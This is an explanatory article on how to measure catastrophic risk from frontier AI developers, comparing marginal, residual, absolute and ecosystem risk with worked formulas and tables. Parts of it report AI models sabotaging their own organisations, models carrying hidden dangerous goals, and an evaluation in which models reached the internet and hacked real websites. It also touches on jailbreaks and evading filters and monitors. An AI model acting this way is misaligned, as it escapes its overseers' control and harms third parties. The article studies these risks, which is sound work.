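# Residual risk versus absolute risk: what one AI developer adds, and what would follow if the whole industry did the same

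## What residual, marginal and absolute risk mean

Residual, marginal and absolute risk are different ways of stating how much catastrophic risk a frontier developer's AI systems pose to the world. Catastrophic risk is the chance of the most severe harms from advanced AI, such as a biological weapon that kills a great many people or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. If there were only one such company, the three figures would be about the same. Because there are several, an estimate for one company depends on assumptions about the others.

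Suppose a developer sells a chatbot with enough knowledge of biology to help an amateur build a weapon. It has good misuse filters, which are programs that screen conversations and block dangerous requests. Two competitors sell chatbots with the same knowledge and no filters. How much catastrophic risk does the careful developer pose?

A developer's residual risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens through its own systems, even after it has put all its filters in place. Some risk remains because somebody will find a wording that gets past the filters, and somebody else may steal the model and run it without them.

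But some of the people who get past the filters could have got the same answer immediately from a competitor's chatbot. If one of them then causes a catastrophe, it counts towards the careful developer's residual risk because that developer's chatbot contributed, even though the catastrophe would have happened anyway. Marginal risk excludes such cases. It is how much this developer's systems increase the probability of catastrophe, given that everyone else's systems also exist, and in the example it is very small.

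A very small marginal risk is still not zero. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out what would have to be true for a careless competitor to make a developer's own filters pointless. Attackers would have to know that the competitor's model can do what they need and be able to switch to it without much trouble, and the brief calls both conditions "questionable". Two unfiltered models together would also have to offer attackers nothing that one alone does not, which Williams and colleagues think unlikely.

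Ecosystem risk is the total risk from all three companies as they actually behave. It is high here because anyone who wants help with a weapon can get it from two of the three. The careful developer can barely reduce that risk by improving its own filters further.

Absolute risk is how likely a catastrophe would be if both careless competitors were replaced by copies of the careful one, each with the same model behind the same filters. It is far below the ecosystem risk, but probably somewhat above the careful developer's residual risk, because three companies have more users than one and there are more chances for something to get past the filters.

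If the careful developer switches its filters off, its residual risk jumps. Its marginal risk stays small because attackers already had two unfiltered chatbots to choose from, and the ecosystem risk barely moves for the same reason. The absolute risk rises sharply, because it now describes an industry in which nobody filters anything. It also equals the ecosystem risk, since all three companies now do the same thing in reality. The filters therefore made almost no difference to the marginal risk but a large difference to the absolute risk, and both calculations are correct.

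The example fits misuse better than it fits other dangers. A terrorist needs only one chatbot that will help, so a second adds little. But harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, regardless of the advice other companies' chatbots give. And if two companies each have a model that might escape human control, Williams and colleagues see little reason to think the first makes the second harmless, and they worry that the two might make each other worse.

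### Safeguards, safety frameworks and risk reports

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a misuse filter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists several. To protect its better-protected models from people who might misuse or steal them, Anthropic runs misuse filters in real time, vets the users it exempts from them, rewards outsiders who find ways around them, and guards the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. It also considers the possibility that a model might itself sabotage the organisation that uses it, and addresses this with internal monitoring, security controls, and audits that look for dangerous goals in the model.

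A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A typical rule is roughly that once a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, the developer will maintain filters and theft protection of a certain strength. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen in October 2025, adding Shanghai AI Lab. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, is one of these frameworks.

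Frameworks set rules in advance, but developers also publish two kinds of document about models that already exist. A system card accompanies the release of a single model and describes its capabilities and behaviour. A risk report covers all of a company's models and safeguards together and gives the company's judgement of how much risk remains. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) says every developer of advanced models should publish a framework, system cards and, at least every six months, a risk report.

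### Anthropic's two-part definition

Anthropic divides its February report into four categories of catastrophic risk and sets out to assess two levels of risk for each. The "marginal" risk is the risk that its systems impose "over and above the risks posed by other AI developers' systems". The "absolute" risk is the risk there would be across the industry "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours".

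Absolute risk is the risk in a hypothetical world where every AI company is a copy of Anthropic, so nobody can measure it directly. A finding that absolute risk is low is therefore not evidence about how dangerous today's industry is, since it would hold even if every competitor were reckless.

Absolute risk can also be higher than the real industry's total risk, because the hypothetical gives every developer Anthropic's models as well as its practices. If Anthropic is ahead in capability, the imagined industry has more powerful models than the real one, and its risk may be greater even if Anthropic's safeguards are the best of any developer's. The definition also doesn't specify how many developers the imagined industry has or how many people use their products, and the answer could depend heavily on both.

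One advantage of the hypothetical is that Anthropic knows its own models and safeguards. To estimate its marginal risk, it also has to know its competitors', and companies often keep those details to themselves. Williams and colleagues nonetheless hold that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are too rare to provide good statistics on their probability, but one can sometimes compare two situations without knowing the probability in either. Which consideration matters more presumably depends on the baseline, the situation one compares the model with. The baseline could be a world without modern AI, or one with the models that competitors sell today.

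Anthropic kept both assessments in its next report, dated August 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026) approved of this in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### How the words clash

Outside AI, risk managers mostly use a different pair of terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the level before anyone has taken measures against it, from residual risk, the level afterwards. The engineers then check the residual risk against a limit they set beforehand. This works well enough for a chemical plant, where residual risk is the danger that remains from the plant. It would be odd to ask how much of that danger the neighbours would have faced anyway from some other, worse plant.

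In the section of its policy on what a risk report must contain, Anthropic uses "absolute" for what these engineers call residual. It commits to analysing "remaining absolute risk", which it explains as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". "Absolute" here seems to mean only that the risk isn't compared with anyone else's. But later in the policy, Anthropic writes of the "absolute level of risk being imposed industry-wide by AI systems such as ours", which is much closer to the meaning in the February report. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the danger of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 fits the narrower use. In it, Anthropic assessed a single company's model with its safeguards and found "similar but low levels of absolute risk" along several routes to catastrophe.

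Williams and colleagues at GovAI use "absolute risk" in another sense, to mean the total amount of risk, whereas marginal risk is a difference from a baseline. For the industry as it stands, absolute risk in this sense is ecosystem risk, which is actual rather than hypothetical. Ziosi and colleagues use the term in the same way when they warn that absolute risk could rise across the ecosystem without anyone detecting it.

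The most awkward case is probably *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that compares government guidance with company policy. *Responsible Scaling* recommends that developers define their risk limits as "absolute risk above a given baseline", and gives the example of a 0.01 percentage-point chance of an AI-caused biological catastrophe. By GovAI's definition, a risk above a baseline is marginal. "Absolute" here presumably means that the difference is stated in percentage points rather than as a ratio, as it often does in medical research.

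Risk management contrasts residual risk with inherent risk, while Anthropic's report contrasts marginal risk with absolute risk. The most likely explanation for pairing "residual" with "absolute" is that residual and marginal risk are both what remains after a subtraction. Residual risk in the engineers' sense is the danger of a company's models minus what its safeguards prevent. The risk a company adds is the whole industry's risk minus the risk there would be without that company. Calling this added risk "residual" is understandable, but it invites people to confuse it with the risk left after safeguards, and the filter example shows how much the two can differ. Anthropic's phrase "remaining absolute risk" adds to the confusion, because there the leftover risk is the absolute risk.

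From here on, "marginal" is the word for what a company adds, and "residual" keeps its engineering sense:

| Term | Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | The risk from one developer's systems with its safeguards in place | How dangerous are this company's systems? |
| Marginal risk | The risk one developer's systems add to a baseline, which is the risk from other developers unless the text names another | Did this company make things worse? |
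| Absolute risk | The industry-wide risk if every developer had models and practices like this one's | Would this conduct be safe as a norm? |
| Ecosystem risk | The total risk from all developers as they actually behave | How dangerous is the industry now? |

### Why one number can't answer both questions

No single figure can show both whether a company has made things worse and whether its conduct would be safe as a norm. Answering the first question means imagining this company gone and every other company unchanged, while answering the second means imagining that every company acts as this one does. There is no reason to expect the same answer to both, and the answers differ most when all the companies are behaving badly.

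If none of the three chatbots is filtered, each company can truthfully say that its own product adds little to the danger, because anyone with bad intentions could use the other two. The danger is still high, and adding up the three companies' figures would understate it, because the sum of three small numbers is also small.

Williams and colleagues use an analogy from asbestos mining. A worker spends a career at five mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No owner protects the workers. Each owner can correctly say that protection at that mine alone would not have saved this worker, who would still have been exposed at the other four. If that is a good defence, nobody is responsible for the death, which is hard to accept. Williams and colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions would hold each company liable.

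Anthropic's policy commits it to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is relatively limited. Some critics want to drop the marginal figure altogether. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* complains that "Marginal risk gives us baby steps towards catastrophe". One reader objected that people who build advanced AI defend their work because they think their participation improves the odds of a good future, not because they think the added risk is small. The critic replied that the post was aimed at the standing the concept has acquired and its use to excuse risks nobody should take. That criticism seems fair against anyone who treats a low marginal figure as proof of safety. But it doesn't make the marginal figure useless, because someone still has to work out whether a given company's departure would make the world safer, and the absolute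 figure doesn't help with that.

If every developer stopped building more powerful models, the absolute risk from such models would be about as low as it could be, so a pause works very well as a norm for the whole industry. But Anthropic argues in its policy that one careful developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen so far, and a company that wants to keep building has an obvious interest in believing the argument. Still, the low absolute risk under an industry-wide pause can't be used to refute the argument, since it would be equally low whether or not a lone pause did any good.

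## How developers' risks combine, and what a safeguard is worth

Whether one company's safeguards do any good by themselves depends on how its risk combines with everyone else's. The risks could combine in at least four ways. Accidents at different companies might be unrelated. An attacker blocked by one company's filters might use another company's chatbot. A company's progress might push its rivals to take more risks. Or all the companies might have the same flaw and fail together.

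The percentages in the worked examples are illustrative, because nobody has reliable real ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable" and recommends that companies base their decisions mainly on a model's capabilities. The examples have five developers, each with some chance of causing a catastrophe over the same period, say ten years. They treat two catastrophes as no worse than one.

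### Independent accidents

Suppose each company has a model that might escape its control, and an escape at one company has no bearing on the chance of an escape at another. Write pᵢ for the chance that developer i has such an accident. The world avoids a catastrophe only if all five developers avoid one, so the total risk is:

Ecosystem risk = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol Π means the product of the terms for all the developers. If one careful developer has a 1% chance of an accident and four careless ones have a 10% chance each, the chance that nobody has an accident is 0.99 × 0.9⁴, or about 65.0%. The ecosystem risk is therefore about 35.0%.

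Without the careful developer, the other four would have an ecosystem risk of 34.4%, so its marginal risk is 0.66 percentage points. One can also get this figure directly:

Marginal risk = pᵢ × Π(1 − pⱼ), multiplying over the other developers j

This is the chance that only the careful developer has an accident. It is lower than 1% because, in about a third of the cases where the careful developer has an accident, at least one other developer has one too.

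For the absolute risk, one replaces the four careless developers with copies of the careful one. With N developers in total:

Absolute risk = 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

If five developers each pose a 1% risk, their combined risk is 4.9%. The same company could therefore correctly report a marginal risk of 0.66%, a residual risk of 1% or an absolute risk of 4.9%. All three are far below the 35.0% risk that the world actually faces.

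Now suppose all five are careless, with a 10% risk each. The ecosystem risk is 41.0%. Each company's marginal risk is 6.6%, and the five marginal risks sum to 32.8%. The remaining 8 points, roughly, come from cases in which two or more companies have accidents. As with the asbestos mines, no single company made the difference in these cases, so no company's marginal risk includes them.

If one of the five then adopts safeguards that cut its risk from 10% to 1%, the ecosystem risk falls by 5.9 points, from 41.0% to 35.0%. The company's marginal risk falls by the same amount, because it is the ecosystem risk minus the risk from the other four, which hasn't changed. This holds however the risks combine, as long as the others don't react.

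The company's absolute risk falls by 36.1 points, from 41.0% to 4.9%. This is about six times the 5.9-point fall in ecosystem risk, because absolute risk is calculated as if all five companies had adopted the safeguards, when only one has. If the companies adopted them one after another, the first would lower the ecosystem risk by 5.9 points and the last by 8.6, and all five reductions would add up to 36.1. Later adoptions lower the risk more because the other companies are by then less likely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

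The absolute figure is thus a good guide to a safeguard's worth if every other developer is going to copy it. Anthropic hopes for something like this, and its February report describes a strategy of developing risk-reducing practices, lowering their cost and then "exporting" them to other developers. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that all four rivals copy the new safeguards, and that otherwise none do. The expected fall in ecosystem risk is then 11.9 points, about twice the fall if only one company uses them.

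Marginal risk also has an odd property when all the developers are equally dangerous, which is that it doesn't keep rising as they get worse:

| Each developer's own risk | Ecosystem risk | Each developer's marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.96% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 0.009% |

With five equal developers, the marginal risk can never exceed 8.2%. If each developer's own risk rises past the level that produces this maximum, the marginal risk falls, because the other four are already so likely to cause a catastrophe that a fifth adds little. This is a problem for anyone who wants to limit only marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues' example of a risk threshold is a cap on how many percentage points the likelihood of some harm may increase, and they mention elsewhere that a company might accept an increase of 0.01% in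 the risk of a malicious actor getting a biological weapon. If regulators capped marginal accident risk at 0.01 percentage points, five developers who were each 90% likely to destroy the world would all be within the limit. Regulators would presumably not allow this, but they would need some figure other than marginal risk to justify refusing.

All this depends on the assumption that two catastrophes are no worse than one. That is reasonable for human extinction, which can only happen once, but much less so for an accident that kills ten thousand people, since two such accidents kill twenty thousand. If we instead count the expected number of accidents, a company's marginal risk equals its own risk. The careful developer adds 0.01 expected accidents however reckless its competitors are, and cutting any company's risk from 10% to 1% always prevents 0.09 expected accidents.

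### Misuse when attackers can switch

For a terrorist, as with the three chatbots earlier, one unguarded model is enough. Let pᵢ now be the chance of a catastrophe if developer i's model were the only one available. If the terrorist always picks the least guarded capable model, then:

Ecosystem risk = the largest pᵢ

Marginal risk = the largest pᵢ − the largest pⱼ among the other developers

Absolute risk = pᵢ

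On this assumption, five equally guarded models are no more useful to the terrorist than one, so the absolute risk equals the company's own figure.

If five equally unguarded developers each have a 10% risk, the ecosystem risk is also 10%, because they all offer the same help to the same people. Each developer's marginal risk is zero, because any of the other four could take its place, so the five marginal risks sum to zero.

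Suppose one company installs a perfect filter. The company's absolute risk drops from 10% to zero. Its marginal risk was already zero, and the ecosystem risk stays at 10% because the terrorist still has four models to choose from. The same happens when the second, third and fourth companies install the filter. The ecosystem risk falls to zero only when the fifth company installs it.

Just before that, the fifth company's marginal risk was 10%, up from zero at the start, though the company had done nothing different. It would be strange to hold it responsible for the whole danger merely because the others improved first, or to say that the first four filters achieved nothing when the fifth would have been useless without them.

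The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, is one way to share out the responsibility. Imagine that the companies enter the market one at a time. Note how much each company raises the risk when it enters, then average that over every order in which they could have arrived:

Shapley value of developer i = the average, over all N! orders, of (the risk with i and everyone before it − the risk with only those before it)

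Five companies can arrive in 120 orders. Whichever unguarded company comes first raises the risk from zero to 10%, and the other four add nothing. Each company comes first in 24 of the 120 orders, so its Shapley value is 10 × 24/120 = 2 points. The five values add up to the full 10 points, as Shapley values always do. If one company installs the perfect filter, its share falls from 2 points to zero, and each of the other four shares rises to 2.5 points.

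One can do the same for independent accidents. If all five developers have a 10% risk, the total risk is 41.0%, and each developer is responsible for 8.2 percentage points of it. If one developer has a 1% risk and the other four have 10%, the total is 35.0%, of which the careful developer is responsible for about 0.8 points and each of the others for about 8.6.

These divisions seem fair, but they don't predict what would happen if a company left. In the misuse example, no unguarded company could lower the risk by 2 points by shutting down. A regulator allocating a fine might find the Shapley value useful, but a company that wants to know what its departure would accomplish needs the marginal risk.

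As Williams and colleagues argue, we can't assume that every attacker will switch models. Suppose each of the five companies starts with a fifth of the would-be attackers, and so accounts for 2 of the 10 points of risk, and that 80% of the attackers who meet a filter go to an unguarded model if there is one. Each of the first four filters then prevents 0.4 points of risk. The fifth prevents the remaining 8.4 points, because no unguarded model is left.

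| Companies with the safeguard | Independent accidents (10% cut to 1%) | Misuse, all attackers switch (perfect filter) | Misuse, 80% switch (perfect filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 10% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 10% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 10% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |

So the first filter has some value unless every attacker it blocks switches to another company. But if most do switch, nearly all of the benefit comes when the last company installs the filter. Each company's absolute risk falls by the full 10 points when it installs the filter, whether it goes first or last.

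### Rivals who respond

In the examples so far, the other developers carry on as before no matter what one company does. That is probably unrealistic, because a new competitor with a good model could make the others rush.

Go back to independent accidents, with four careless developers at 10%. A careful developer enters with a risk of 1%, and the four respond by cutting corners, so that their risk rises to 11% each. If qⱼ is a rival's risk without the new company and rⱼ its risk afterwards, then:

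Full marginal risk = Π(1 − qⱼ) − (1 − pᵢ) × Π(1 − rⱼ)

The first product is the chance that the world was safe before the new company entered, and the second is the chance that it is safe now. With these numbers, the formula gives 0.9⁴ − 0.99 × 0.89⁴, or about 0.035, so the ecosystem risk rises from 34.4% to 37.9%. The careful developer has added 3.5 percentage points, over five times the 0.66 points calculated by holding its rivals' risks fixed.

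Better safeguards at the careful developer would hardly help. Even if it eliminated its own accidents, its entry would still add 2.9 points through its effect on rivals. To reduce that effect, it would have to stop them from rushing, for example by keeping its research secret.

The absolute risk does not include this effect. It stays at 4.9% however the real rivals respond, because the calculation replaces them with copies that each have a 1% risk. A company could therefore have a low absolute risk, and a low marginal risk by the usual calculation, and still do a lot of harm.

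But rivals could also respond by becoming safer. If each of them follows the careful developer's example and cuts its risk from 10% to 9%, the ecosystem risk falls to 32.1%, which is 2.3 points lower than if the careful developer didn't exist. A cut of about a quarter of a percentage point at each rival would be enough to offset the risk the careful developer adds. Whether the careful developer does good or harm overall therefore depends on effects too small to measure.

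The "acceleration dynamics" section of Anthropic's February report describes several ways the company's work could speed up other developers. They might train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (a practice called distillation, which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent). They might learn Anthropic's methods from leaks or by studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success might also attract more investment to the whole industry. Anthropic concedes that it may be helping others to build systems as risky as its own without matching safeguards.

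Anthropic doesn't conclude that faster progress makes the world more dangerous. It leaves researchers and governments less time to prepare, but Anthropic suggests that it could also keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states, or bring very powerful AI while computing hardware is still scarce, which would limit how suddenly things could change. Anthropic calls these effects hard to quantify and describes them as "meaningful caveats" to the low ratings elsewhere in the report. With the illustrative numbers, these effects are several times larger than the risk that was rated low.

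### Shared flaws

Five developers might each have a 1% risk of catastrophe for the same reason. Suppose they all train their models by the same method, and there is a 1% chance that this method produces models with dangerous goals that nobody can detect. Then either all five have a catastrophe or none of them do, so the ecosystem risk is 1%, rather than the 4.9% it would be if their risks were independent.

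If one company fixes its own models, the other four still fail whenever the method is flawed, so the ecosystem risk stays at 1%. The company's absolute risk falls from 1% to zero, but its marginal risk was already zero and doesn't change. The arithmetic is the same as for a terrorist who can switch chatbots, although no switching is involved here. In practice, a company that understands the flaw can tell the others, which could remove the whole risk at once, whereas a company that installs a misuse filter can't install it for its competitors.

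Real failures would probably be partly shared and partly independent. If c is the chance that the common flaw exists and r is the chance of a separate accident at each company, then:

Ecosystem risk = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)ᴺ

With c and r both at 0.5%, each company has a risk of about 1%, and the five together have a risk of 3.0%.

A shared flaw lowers ecosystem risk because ecosystem risk, as defined here, is the chance of at least one catastrophe. But it raises the chance that every company fails. If five companies each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently and one in a hundred if a shared flaw makes them fail together. The shared flaw is therefore much worse if companies whose models still worked could have helped to contain the models that failed.

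Insurers worry about this because a company that insures thousands of customers can go bankrupt if they all claim at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems that act on their own, lists ways that could happen. Attackers could corrupt every developer's training data. Someone could find a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) that works on every model. A malicious instruction could copy itself from one AI agent to another. There could be a security flaw in a protocol that nearly every agent uses, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data.

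Shared flaws also complicate absolute risk. The formula 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ is correct only if the imaginary companies fail independently, but they are copies of one company, with similar models and practices, so they would presumably share many flaws. For a developer with a 1% risk, the absolute risk could be from 1%, if all the failures are shared, to 4.9%, if none are. Cutting a developer's risk from 10% to 1% lowers its absolute risk by 9 points if all the failures are shared and by 36.1 points if none are. Anthropic's definition doesn't specify whether the failures are shared or independent.

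### Which threats fit which pattern

Anthropic gave the same rating under both measures in all four threat categories of its February report. For sabotage by its models, for instance, it judged the marginal risk "very low but not negligible" and believed the same was true of the absolute risk. The ratings can match even if the absolute risk is higher. If five identical companies each had a 0.01% risk, their combined risk would be at most 0.05%, and "very low" could easily describe both figures. But if the risks grow, the two measures could give different ratings, and the size of the difference will depend on the kind of threat.

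**Weapons misuse** best fits the pattern in which attackers switch models. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as intentional, single-agent and linear, meaning that a malicious person uses one capable model and the path from there to the harm is direct. Anthropic thinks that without filters like its own, attackers could fairly easily get lasting help from "their choice of AI model", because widely known jailbreaks defeat most models' trained refusals.

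However, the models would have to be about equally useful, and sometimes they aren't. Anthropic ran a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 with its safeguards removed scored 42%, and those who had the more capable Claude Opus 4, also without safeguards, scored 63%. If these averages are right, an attacker who can't get past the stronger model's filters would get much less help from the weaker model, so the filters are worth something even when the weaker model has none. But the evidence is weak, because the margins of error were 11 and 13 points and every plan written with the stronger model still contained critical failures. The filters would also lose this value once somebody released an equally capable model without them.

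The formula for switching fits misuse less well once every company has good filters. Attackers then have to wait for a filter to fail, and with five companies there are five that could. In an earlier analysis quoted in its February report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks for its filters to be available on at most one day in five to ten. (It has since reported that it knew of none in the last six months or more.) If five companies each had such a jailbreak available one day in ten, independently of each other, at least one chatbot would be vulnerable on 41% of days. If the same jailbreaks worked on all five, that would fall to 10%. Anthropic also expects a non-expert to need help for weeks or months, and an attacker who had to keep moving between chatbots might never finish. So the absolute risk from misuse is probably somewhere between the formula for switching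 and the formula for independent accidents, but it's not clear where.

A company may also be wrong about its own filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's February assessment overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Still, it has revised its February rating from very low to low, and it now considers other undiscovered gaps more likely. An error like this barely affects the marginal risk if attackers already have an unguarded model to use. But it has its full effect on the absolute risk, because in an industry of Anthropic copies, every company would have left the same filters off.

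**Theft of model weights** could follow either of two patterns, depending on whether the thief keeps the model private or shares it. A criminal group that wants a private model without filters will steal from whichever capable developer has the worst security, so extra security at one company mostly sends the group elsewhere. If the thief shares the model, a theft from any of the five developers is enough to give everyone an unguarded model, and the other companies' filters would then do little good. The formula for independent accidents gives the chance of at least one such theft, which would be 41.0% if each company had a 10% chance.

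Anthropic considers both kinds of theft in its February report and judges the second unlikely, because the thief would have to keep the model in circulation without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. It believes most attackers would find its weights difficult to steal, except for sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. A state might not treat the companies as interchangeable. If it wants the best model in the world, only one company has it, and under the marginal measure, good security at that company is worth about as much as if it had no competitors.

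**Misaligned behaviour inside a company**, where a model sabotages the organisation using it, looks most like an independent accident. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses this danger within a single generic developer, whose models can change its code, its infrastructure and possibly the process that trains and tests them. Such an analysis might help someone estimate pᵢ, but it can't show whether failures at different companies are independent, because it covers only one company.

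There are reasons to doubt that developers' risks are independent. Some of Anthropic's customers are other frontier developers, and one of the eight routes to catastrophe in its February report is that its model sabotages research at one of them. If several developers rely on the same model to write their code, they are all exposed to its flaws. Anthropic monitors part of its internal use for sabotage, but for outside customers it has nothing aimed at sabotage beyond ordinary channels for reporting problems.

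Companies can make the same mistakes even when they don't use each other's models. As thezvi recounts, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This looks like a shared flaw, since two leading companies failed to contain their models during tests. But it is also an example of a rival responding in a way that lowers risk, because OpenAI's failure led Anthropic to discover its own. It is unclear how far the two effects offset each other.

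Some dangers don't fit any of the formulas, because they have no pᵢ. Chin points out that interactions between AI systems can cause harm that nobody can trace to any one system. If two companies' trading agents together set off a financial crash that neither would have caused alone, each agent's chance of causing a crash by itself is zero, and so is any total calculated from those chances. Marginal risk still makes sense here, because the crash would not have happened without either company. But it counts the whole crash against each company, so the marginal risks sum to twice the total. The Shapley value would assign half to each.

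The risk from **acceleration of AI research** depends mainly on how rivals respond. AI systems could take over most of the work of improving AI, and progress could become too fast for anyone to manage. The first company to reach that point could put great pressure on its competitors to follow, possibly with weaker safeguards. Anthropic nonetheless rated this risk very low in February under both measures, because it judged that its best model was far from able to fully automate its research. None of the 16 staff members it surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

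METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the report doesn't adequately support this rating. METR objects to the size of the survey and to the way Anthropic framed its questions, and adds that the argument leaves out the acceleration that could come before full automation. That earlier acceleration is especially important if the harm comes through rivals, because competitors can start to hurry before any laboratory is fully automated. The same 16 people gave a median estimate that the model raised their productivity by 100%. METR has found that people are bad at this kind of estimate, so the figure may be unreliable. But if it is even roughly right, Anthropic's work had already accelerated a good deal when the company rated the risk very low.

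The absolute measure may be especially misleading for this threat. Anthropic worries, among other things, that an authoritarian regime could gain a self-reinforcing lead in AI and turn it into lasting military power. That danger comes from one developer being far ahead of the rest. The absolute measure assumes a hypothetical industry where every developer has similar models, which excludes part of the danger. Some risk would remain in that industry, because countries with no frontier developer could still fall behind those that have one, and copies of the same company might still race each other.

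## Choosing and measuring the baseline for added risk

A model's marginal risk depends on what one compares it with. Around the start of 2024, when the term became common in AI policy, researchers compared AI models with web search and other existing tools. Within about a year, some companies were comparing their models with each other's.

### From web search to competitors' models

The comparison with web search came out of a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards. Several studies had warned that such models could help people make biological weapons, break into computers or run scams. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should ask how much open models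 add to the risk of misuse beyond that from closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, or from older technologies such as web search, and that most of these studies had not made such a comparison. If a model tells someone facts about a dangerous virus that are also on Wikipedia, it has added little to the risk.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, traces the idea of added risk to an earlier policy brief. Kapoor and colleagues turned it into six steps: name the threat and the attacker, estimate the risk without open models, describe existing defences, look for evidence of what open models add, ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still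 be correct, but it can't by itself show that open models add risk.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two dangers. They judged that open models added little risk of cyberattacks, because attackers have long had software that automatically finds weaknesses in other software, and defenders can use the same tools. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open models made it much easier for non-experts, could run on a phone, and had already caused real harm. Both judgements concern the models of early 2024, and the researchers expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

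The US government took up the approach a few months later. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, published a report on open-weight models in July 2024, as an executive order had required. According to its *Background* chapter, most people who commented on the plan agreed that it should look at marginal risk. They included companies with an interest in open models, such as Meta and Databricks, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which does not sell models.

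NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from smaller models and from non-AI technologies such as search engines. It also had to come from weights released in the future, beyond those already public.

Because of the last condition, the baseline moves as each new release becomes part of the world with which NTIA would compare the next one. NTIA reasoned that nobody can recall weights that are already public, so restrictions work best on future models. But it also warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. In its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter, NTIA advised against restricting open weights at the time. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*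 (2024) quotes the agency's concession that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

NTIA wanted to know whether the government should treat open models differently from closed ones, so comparing the two made sense. But a company can't settle how strong its own filters should be by comparing itself with its competitors.

Companies began to compare their risk with competitors' anyway. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen developers with safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Some frameworks have competitor clauses, which let a company lower its safeguards when a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind a lower score for how it defines acceptable risk, because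 the third version of its framework lets the company justify releasing a model based on its added risk relative to competitors.

### One model, four baselines

Williams and colleagues list four examples of a baseline: human performance, the state of the world at a past date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a company measures how often novices complete some step in making a weapon, and 8% succeed with its new model. With made-up but plausible figures for the alternatives, the same 8% gives four different results:

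| What the novices have instead | How many succeed | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the technology of 2023 | 2% | 6 points |
| The company's previous model | 6% | 2 points |
| The best competitor's model | 7% | 1 point |
| Help from a human expert | 10% | −2 points |

The model could still be harmful despite the negative number in the last row, because experts are scarce and most would refuse to help a terrorist, whereas one model can help thousands of people at once. A human baseline is therefore more useful for describing what a model can do than for estimating how much risk it adds. Even for that purpose it needs care, and Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers must make their human baselines more rigorous and transparent for the comparisons to be meaningful.

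A company's own previous model is a convenient baseline because the company has full access to both models and can run identical tests on them. Williams and colleagues cite as an example the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release testing of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison works well for detecting a sudden jump in capability. But if a company improves its models gradually, each comparison will show only a small increase, even if the total increase since its first model is large.

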